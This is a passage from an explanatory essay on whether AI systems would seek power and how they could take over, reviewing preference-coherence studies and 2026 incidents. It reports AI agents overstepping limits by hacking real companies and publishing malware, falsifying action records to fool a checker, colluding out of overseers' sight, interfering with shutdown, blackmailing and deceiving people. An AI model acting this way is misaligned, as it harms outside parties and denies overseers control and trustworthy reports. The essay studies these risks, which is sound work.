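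Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe includes the premise that there will be strong incentives to build AIs that plan and that understand what they could do with power. This is plausible, but a company that wants software written within a week only needs an AI that can plan a week ahead.

### Is the danger in the plan or in the planner?

Some people think it makes little difference how an AI chooses its plans, because any plan good enough for a very hard task would include taking control. Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines picking a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that would succeed in creating a fast-running emulation of a human brain. Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody who hates humans wrote it, because such an ambitious project has to acquire a lot of resources and survive interference,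 and most ways of doing both are bad for us.

Turner argues that this confuses instrumental convergence, a claim about most *goals*, with "success-conditioned convergence", Turner's term for the claim that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Both depend on the AI's "psychology", by which Turner means anything that affects how it chooses its next action.

Suppose that the best dangerous plan for some task has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the best safe plan has a 60 per cent chance. These figures depend on the world, not on the AI. An AI that cares only about success will choose the dangerous plan, while one that refuses to harm people will choose the safe plan and fail more often. The difference of 30 percentage points is the *alignment tax*, and whether an AI accepts it depends on the AI. If there were no safe plan, attempting the task would be dangerous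 whatever the AI was like. Bensinger's thought experiment also relies on an assumption about psychology, because picking plans at random is itself a way of choosing.

One reader replies that a count of plans can still be a good first explanation. Suppose an open door connects two containers of gas. If you close it, you will almost certainly not trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements are that uneven. In principle, you could trap more by tracking every particle and moving the door at the right moments, but that hardly makes the explanation wrong. Turner allows for a weaker conjecture of this kind, that training an AI hard for success might by default produce one that chooses dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

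The strength of the analogy depends on how an AI finds its plans. An AI that learned to plan from human writing would not pick them at random, and most human plans for big projects involve budgets, permission and other people's help. The Moon landings took enormous resources, but NASA got them from Congress. This is less reassuring for tasks that no human knows how to do. An AI would then have to search for whatever works, and its developers might not recognise a dangerous plan when they saw one.

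### Services and language agents

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that superhuman ability has to take the form of a single agent. In his model, *Comprehensive AI Services*, developers build many systems that each do a limited job. One might design bridges, another look for weaknesses in the designs, and another estimate costs. The bridge-designing system could be far better than any person, but its job would still end once it had produced a design. Developers could even automate AI research this way, with services that propose, train and test other services. None of these systems would need a goal that covered the whole world.

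The main difficulty is that somebody could connect these services in a loop, so that one sets targets, another makes plans and another carries them out. The result would be an agent, and customers might well prefer it to separate tools. Drexler gives a reason to think that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence without building a general optimiser, but someone could still build one.

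The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini accept that people will build agents, but argue that one type is easier to align. A *language agent* is a program that keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, and uses a language model to reason about them. Its developers can tell it in plain English to organise a party, instead of expressing the goal as a reward function. Because it doesn't have to learn the goal by trial and error, it is less likely to learn the wrong one. People can also read its plans before it acts on them.

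These advantages depend on the sentences actually controlling the agent. They could be lost if the language model inside it has preferences of its own, or reasons in ways it does not write down. Developers also now train many models to reason before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. This brings back some of the trial and error that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid.

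Goldstein later helped to test whether models have such preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on the one they chose. The models tended to prefer shorter tasks more strongly when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Neither tendency has much to do with gaining control, but it is hard to see why a developer would want either, which suggests that a model's preferences do not come only from its written instructions.

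### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In the largest early test, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found evidence that language models increasingly have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order to balance out any habit of picking the first or second.

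They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for answers that change from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

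This fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the pizza customer's. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

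A model can rank outcomes consistently without ranking power highest. The models' utilities were moderately correlated with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI, and this correlation did not grow with capability. More capable models tended to rank coercive power lower, with some exceptions. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. This resembles the instrumental goal of keeping final goals unchanged, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that today's models actively resist such changes.

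Wang and colleagues found a similar trend when models had to do what they chose. On a set of 200 questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend came from weaker models that strongly favoured options in a particular position. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. For tasks taken from real occupations, it was −0.25, which could easily be chance.

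A stricter test gives less clear-cut results. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One such "ladder" might describe increasingly strong protection for an endangered species. They kept 100 ladders and asked models to compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with consistent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same unrelated outcome.

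On average, only 59.5 per cent of the resulting curves kept their order all the way up. The models usually knew which version was better, since they chose it about 97 per cent of the time when comparing two versions directly. Letting a model reason before answering generally helped, but not always:

| Model | Curves in order without reasoning | Curves in order with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
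| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini version in both columns, so larger models were not reliably more consistent. This comparison covers only one family of models, whereas Wang and colleagues' 20 models ranged much more widely in ability. The test is also strict, because a single small dip makes a curve fail. Most curves rose overall, so the models seem to have had real preferences that were too rough to give an exact ranking.

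Averaging can hide inconsistencies in a model's choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for example an act of disloyalty or an act of cruelty. They tested each model at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. A single ranking fitted 36 of these sets if the model had to follow it at least half of the time for each pair, but only eight if it had to follow it at least 90 per cent of the time. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases.

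When Wasson and colleagues averaged the answers over severity and order, four of the five models appeared to have a neat moral ranking. For three of them, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so their results may overstate how consistent a model would be on any one occasion. However, Wasson and colleagues tested the models without reasoning, and Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest reasoning would have helped some of them.

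Even a very consistent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote entries for an imaginary competition. Some prompts said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked highly, and others named an outcome it ranked low. Judges who did not know which entries were which preferred those written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, about what we would expect by chance.

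The models could have done better work, because urging them to make an effort produced the preferred version 76.8 per cent of the time. They also did worse when a win would fund something obviously harmful, so the stakes made some difference, but the models' own rankings did not. An agent like the one in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model would have worked harder for the outcomes it valued more. At least in this setting, the models acted more like assistants following instructions.

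An AI might also fail to represent somebody else's preferences consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. We can infer little from this about what the models themselves favour, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an AI safe by having it maximise a user's utility.

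### Systematic and erratic errors

An AI that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele and colleagues tested for this by giving models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, so a model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias. Variance measures how much the model's answers differ from each other, and it is high when the model picks a different wrong answer each time. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the errors are entirely systematic and 1 if they are entirely erratic.

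Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors became. This was true even across different attempts at the same question, so it was not only because hard questions take longer.

Larger Qwen3 models erred more systematically on easy questions and more erratically on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

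Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But error-incoherence is only the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has 40 units of squared bias and 20 of variance, and a larger one has 5 and 10. Error-incoherence doubles from one third to two thirds, although the larger model has half the variance.

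The tasks also had clear right answers, and developers had trained the models to find them. Hägele and colleagues warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, systematic errors could come to dominate as models improve. Their experiments did not test this case, which matters most for the expansion claim.

Erratic behaviour would still hinder a long plan. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step and never recovered, it would complete a hundred-step plan only about 37 per cent of the time. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an AI acting in the real world often can't try again. It would need to notice and correct its mistakes along the way, which is also what developers want from an AI that can work on its own for days.

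## What do today's AI agents do when they can gain more access or resources?

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. These cases are the best evidence so far of what agents do with access that nobody meant to give them. The expansion claim is about agents that gather access, money or computing power for whatever they might do later. An agent that breaks rules only to finish a task can do a lot of damage, but it has no reason to keep expanding once the task is done.

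### The Claude incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents. All four happened in exercises in which the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computer. The instructions did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

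Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public Python repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that examine new software, and the model then got into one firm's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

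Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as severe. Such incidents therefore seem rare, but the search didn't measure how often a model would do the same if it had the same opportunity.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now blames *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

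Several experiments on Mythos 5 led to this change. Anthropic showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in its written reasoning only about 1 per cent of the time.

Anthropic also replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, adding signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went beyond its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without these signs. The model stopped using its original route to publish the software only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish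 it in 22 per cent of replays.

The model often carried on when it had doubts, so a sincere mistake can't be the whole explanation. A hidden wish for more access doesn't fit well either, because a model with that wish would have had little reason to stop once it knew for certain that the system was real, unless it feared getting caught.

Another experiment suggests something closer to momentum. Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how long before its next action the reminder came:

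| Reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| None | 0% |

The model seems to have accepted the rule and then forgotten it as its own activity accumulated. If it had deliberately decided to break the rule, it would have had no obvious reason to obey a fresh reminder but ignore one from three turns earlier. Yet it was far from erratic in the sense that Hägele and colleagues measured, since most of its 1,881 actions served the same end. A system whose reasoning is this unreliable can evidently still carry out a long plan.

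Mythos 5 also briefly tried to get money that nobody had given it, to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account. When that failed, it found a free way to register and went on with the exercise. An agent gathering resources for future use would have had reason to keep looking for money, but Mythos 5 sought only enough for the phone number.

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has agreed to investigate independently. Mythos 5's explanations are also harder to trust because 13 per cent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions included an admission that its actions might cause real harm, compared with 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.

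The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real but reached the wrong conclusion. It eventually stopped, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

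### Agents that worked together

The OpenAI case is harder to attribute to momentum. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the company's models escaped a secure test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They had used an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge.

A model can run as many agents at once, and METR and Redwood Research counted more than 1,200 of them on the board in their investigation. OpenAI had unintentionally given the agents tasks with no legitimate solution. Hundreds broke out of their environments. Some falsified records of their actions because they expected an automated checker to read the records. Some gave up their own environments to pass information to other agents.

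Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, was struck by how general the agents' motives were. For example, they put a lot of effort into getting better internet connections because these might help the group in some way, often without a specific idea of how the connections would help them cheat.

This behaviour is much closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted than anything in Anthropic's cases. The agents gathered access before they had a particular use for it, although nobody had told them it was valuable. But an agent can collect general-purpose tools for a limited goal before knowing how it will use them, and these agents still had a benchmark to pass. We would need to see what they did with the access after passing to find out whether it served any further goal.

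### Google, Meta and a test with the internet switched on

In May 2026, an outside security firm, Irregular, was testing Google's Gemini models. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the models reached the open web because of an apparent error in the set-up and got into three companies' systems, reportedly without retrieving any information. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) adds that Google learned of this at the end of July and did not think it needed to tell the public.

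Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had behaved similarly to other companies' models. A source told CNN (2026) that Meta gives models limited internet access in some tests to imitate real threats, and that a rare "issue in the setup" had occurred.

These two cases make it unlikely that the behaviour comes from one company's training methods. They are much weaker evidence about motive, because a model that was told to break into a target and was mistakenly connected to real ones could do all this without having wider access as a goal.

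Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than through a configuration error. The model also took a series of unauthorised actions in that test.

### Shutdown, copying and computing power

Researchers have also tested some of Omohundro's drives directly. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of short maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. In later versions of the test, some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs.

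The models may have interfered because, like Omohundro's chess robot, they couldn't do their task after a shutdown. A more mundane explanation is that they were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may not have known which took priority. When two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, told o3 and a smaller model that allowing shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade later found that some other models interfered even when explicitly told not to, and that the rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording, including how strongly it brought up self-preservation. Confusion therefore probably explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. None of this is evidence of a lasting wish to survive, because the shutdown would have kept the models from finishing their task.

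Tests of self-replication mostly measure ability, because the researchers tell the model to copy itself. At Fudan University in 2024, agents built on two openly available models copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, tested component skills such as renting computers and obtaining a model's files. For 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but it struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running.

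Those results are already old. Mythos 5 spent most of its session on obstacles to opening an account but eventually got past them. But a model that can copy itself when told to may never do so without being told, and in each of Anthropic's four incidents a single copy worked alone.

The clearest report of an agent diverting computing power comes from researchers at Alibaba. While they were training an agent called ROME, it used some of the available processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had mentioned mining. Cryptocurrency is useful for many tasks, so mining it looks more open-ended than Mythos 5's search for a phone number. But trial-and-error training also produces many actions that achieve nothing, and it is unclear whether ROME had any use for the money.

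### Minsky's machine and the 2026 proof

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and it has remained unproven for more than 150 years. This is a good example because the goal sounds harmless.

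An AI has helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct.

Levent Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The work took months of repeated guidance from an expert, according to a magazine report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

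So the proof did not need the Earth's resources. This counts against the idea that any plan good enough for a very hard task would include taking control. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, but it was no more than one company could supply.

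The proof is much weaker evidence about what Minsky's machine would do. That machine has a single final goal and finds its computers are not good enough. Claude worked with a mathematician who chose the direction, at a company that decided how much computing power to provide, and that amount turned out to be enough.

An earlier attempt that failed is closer to Minsky's example. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude couldn't. It produced a lesser result instead, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Minsky's machine would have kept trying to resolve the hypothesis. But this barely tested whether Claude would take more resources, since it may have had no obvious way to get more computers even if it had wanted them.

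Minsky's machine might also have kept going after it succeeded. If its only goal was to have a correct proof, it could go on checking that proof forever, like Bostrom's paperclip counter. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. They then declared "full confidence" and stopped, because they had decided that this was enough certainty and had other things to do.

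Yudkowsky finds the proof alarming for a different reason. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected the hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035. If Yudkowsky is right about the methods, the proof is more relevant to whether an AI could take control than to whether it would try.

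### Why good behaviour now may not last

All of the break-ins happened in tests where the models were told to hack, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The models were supposed to break into a computer, but they were mistaken about whose it was. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. That is plausible, but its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed evidence about whether it was real.

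Repeating the incidents safely means simulating them, and models may notice the simulation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, we can't tell whether they would have done the same in the real world. A model could also behave better than usual because it suspects a test.

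Reading a model's reasoning is a limited safeguard. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

Today's agents also have little chance of gaining lasting control. The repository removed Mythos 5's software within an hour. Most agents would have little reason to attempt a takeover at such poor odds, including those that only want to finish a task and would find control helpful. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a much better chance.

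Finally, the public evidence is about models that are no longer the strongest. AI companies have more capable, unreleased models that outsiders can seldom test. One of the four Claude incidents involved an unreleased model, and Google's break-ins stayed private for about four months.

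## How could an AI extend its control to machines, people and living things?

The models that got out of their tests in 2026 did all their damage through computers. Computers are the easiest things for an AI to control because it can reach them with text alone. But people currently supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that computers need. To gain lasting control, an AI would have to keep those people working or replace them with machines or organisms.

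### Computers and money

An AI needs a password or a software flaw to take over a computer, and it can keep control only if the owner doesn't notice or can't do anything about it. Models are better at breaking into computers than at keeping control of them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, mentions in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. But the Python repository soon removed Mythos 5's software, and owners can disconnect a machine once they find an intruder.

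An AI with access to computers could use money to gain control over other things, by renting servers, ordering parts or paying people. Software can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, but most businesses want to know who is paying them. In the 2025 RepliBench tests, models struggled with identity checks, among other obstacles. An AI could try to earn money honestly. Binder compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand, but AIs could improve quickly because companies want them to be good at business. Even a rich AI could buy only what somebody was willing to sell, and a court could freeze any bank account it used.

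### People

An AI can use people without having much power over them. If it needs a parcel delivered, it can pay a courier the usual fee, and the courier has no reason to ask who is paying.

Models have shown some ability to hire, persuade and coerce people, but much of the evidence comes from older models or artificial tests. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent for at least two months. The model was arguing for the truth, which probably helped. In 96 per cent of runs of a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive who planned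 to replace it.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could become *self-sufficient*, meaning that AIs could maintain themselves and keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. If an AI killed everyone now, it would soon stop running.

Long before robots can do everything, an AI might get by with people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it tells them. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robotics, thinks this could in theory be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee expects it to take far more, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. For example,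 a mine in Chile might need a person there for just 1 per cent of the work.

Cotra wants researchers to track this number, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people. Small groups are also better at keeping secrets. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. Ten people would keep it secret about 90 per cent of the time, but a thousand would almost certainly fail. An AI could avoid this problem by not telling its helpers about the plot. It could also work in the open, since a company or government that willingly followed an AI's advice would have no plot to expose.

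### Robots and repairs

Computers control robots, so an AI that can take over computers can probably take over robots. But there are few robots worth taking over. Cotra says that factories are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that they are not yet very useful.

Cotra attributes the limits of robots mainly to the software that controls them. Binder agrees that the hardware is good enough. He points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These machines lacked a cheap mind to control them. AI systems can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500.

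Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and they heal when cut. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot may cost more to repair than its work is worth. Six years ago, Lee saw Starship's delivery robots, which were simple and worked well, and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't.

Binder's examples show that machines can do skilled work, but those machines all had people nearby to fix them. A self-sufficient AI would need robots that could repair other robots, as well as the factories that made their parts. It would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories going again. Cotra replies that companies have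 good reason to train AIs on this kind of knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years. Part of their disagreement is about how quickly robot production can grow. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would take about 13 years to make 100 million. To get there much sooner, the economy would have to put a large part of its resources into making robots.

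### How fast could a robot economy double?

Binder studies this kind of economy. Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Once robots can do all the work, an economy can build its own workers, and it can grow only as fast as machines can make more machines.

Binder estimates this from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He finds that a fully automated economy using the same production methods could double its output about once a year if it reinvested everything. The robots make little difference to this figure, because a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of non-stop work.

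The first few years would be slower, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

The result also holds under less favourable assumptions. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder assumes robots and computing are ten times as expensive and finds that the economy still doubles in just over two years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* includes separate construction delays for each industry and still finds a doubling time of about a year.

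*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* asks how much faster an economy could grow with better technology. Energy sets one limit. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that it repays its energy in ten days. Even if everything else were free, an economy that ran on these panels could not grow faster than 10 per cent a day, so

shortest doubling time = ln 2 × payback time ≈ 0.69 × 10 days ≈ 7 days

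Binder designs a solar panel that is more like plastic sheeting than a normal panel and lasts only a year. After including cables, batteries, factories and delays, he estimates that the energy system could double in ten days to a month. This limit applies only to energy. Binder says the much longer supply chains for robots and computer chips could slow growth more.

Economists have a general reason to worry about such bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti describe an economy with "weak links", where the scarcest task holds back total output. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, total output is

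Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is below 1, which means that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for another. Suppose σ is 1/2 and there are only two tasks, making chips and everything else, with 10 units of each. Total output is then 5. If robots could do an unlimited amount of everything else, output would rise only to 10.

Binder replies that people could move to whatever tasks robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That seems right for jobs that most people can learn, but less so for the specialist jobs in Lee's chip factories. One reader argues in the comments on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* that chip production could easily be the bottleneck because it is complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder doubts this because chips are a small part of the capital the economy would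 need.

Other critics are wary of the growth models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that earlier forecasts of explosive growth depend on a "knife edge", because even slightly diminishing returns would eventually bring growth back to normal. An economy could still double many times before that happened. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments and concludes that explosive growth is plausible, but that nobody should be very confident it will happen. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum similarly argues that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

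An AI would find it hard to build an economy like this in secret, but it might not have to. Binder expects companies and countries to build it themselves, because anyone who refused would fall behind. The AI would then only need to take control of machines that people had already built.

### Algae as factories

An AI that got rid of people while it still depended on their power stations would soon lose power, so it would first need a production base that could run without them. Robot factories could provide one, but they take time to build and need thousands of suppliers. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could build one faster with organisms, which can make copies of themselves from what they find around them.

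*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents algae as proof that tiny self-copying factories are possible. An alga is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, runs on sunlight, and can copy itself in less than a day. Like all cells, it contains *ribosomes*, molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. Proteins can help to make other materials, including bone and wood. So an AI that could write the right genetic instructions could use existing ribosomes as a general-purpose factory.

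They also argue that an AI could improve on cells. Evolution can only make small changes that are useful straight away, which is why a nerve in a giraffe's neck runs all the way down to its heart and back up again, a detour of several metres. Weak forces hold most proteins in shape, which makes proteins easy for evolution to alter but much weaker than diamond. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose AI services model came up earlier, described machines made from stronger materials in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. These machines would put molecules together piece by piece, and he cautiously estimated that they could double in number every hour.

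Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't be sure an early superintelligence could build these machines. Their best guess is that it could, because they think the work would mostly be thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. They add that their case doesn't depend on this, and the takeover story in their book doesn't use this kind of technology.

Binder agrees that algae grow extremely fast but doubts that they would be much use. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, he says that they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could run an economy. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* suggests that tiny creatures could get round this by merging into larger "biorobots" that build ordinary mines and factories. The creatures would multiply like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days.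 Nobody has made anything like this, but it does show that an organism could be useful just by helping an AI to get started, without powering an economy by itself.

### What AI can do in biology

AI is already good at designing proteins. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new ones, and researchers now do much of this work with AI. Designing whole genomes is harder. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. The natural virus they started from has about 5,400 letters of DNA. *Chlamydomonas*, a common single-celled alga, has more than 100 million, and an AI would have to understand many of them to turn the alga into a factory.

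Robots can also run some experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used an automated laboratory to test about 36,000 mixtures and had cut the cost of making one protein by 40 per cent. People still had to handle the chemicals. An earlier automated laboratory, the A-Lab in Berkeley, reported in 2023 that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. But its software had misread the results, and outside chemists who checked the data concluded that the lab had probably not made any new materials.

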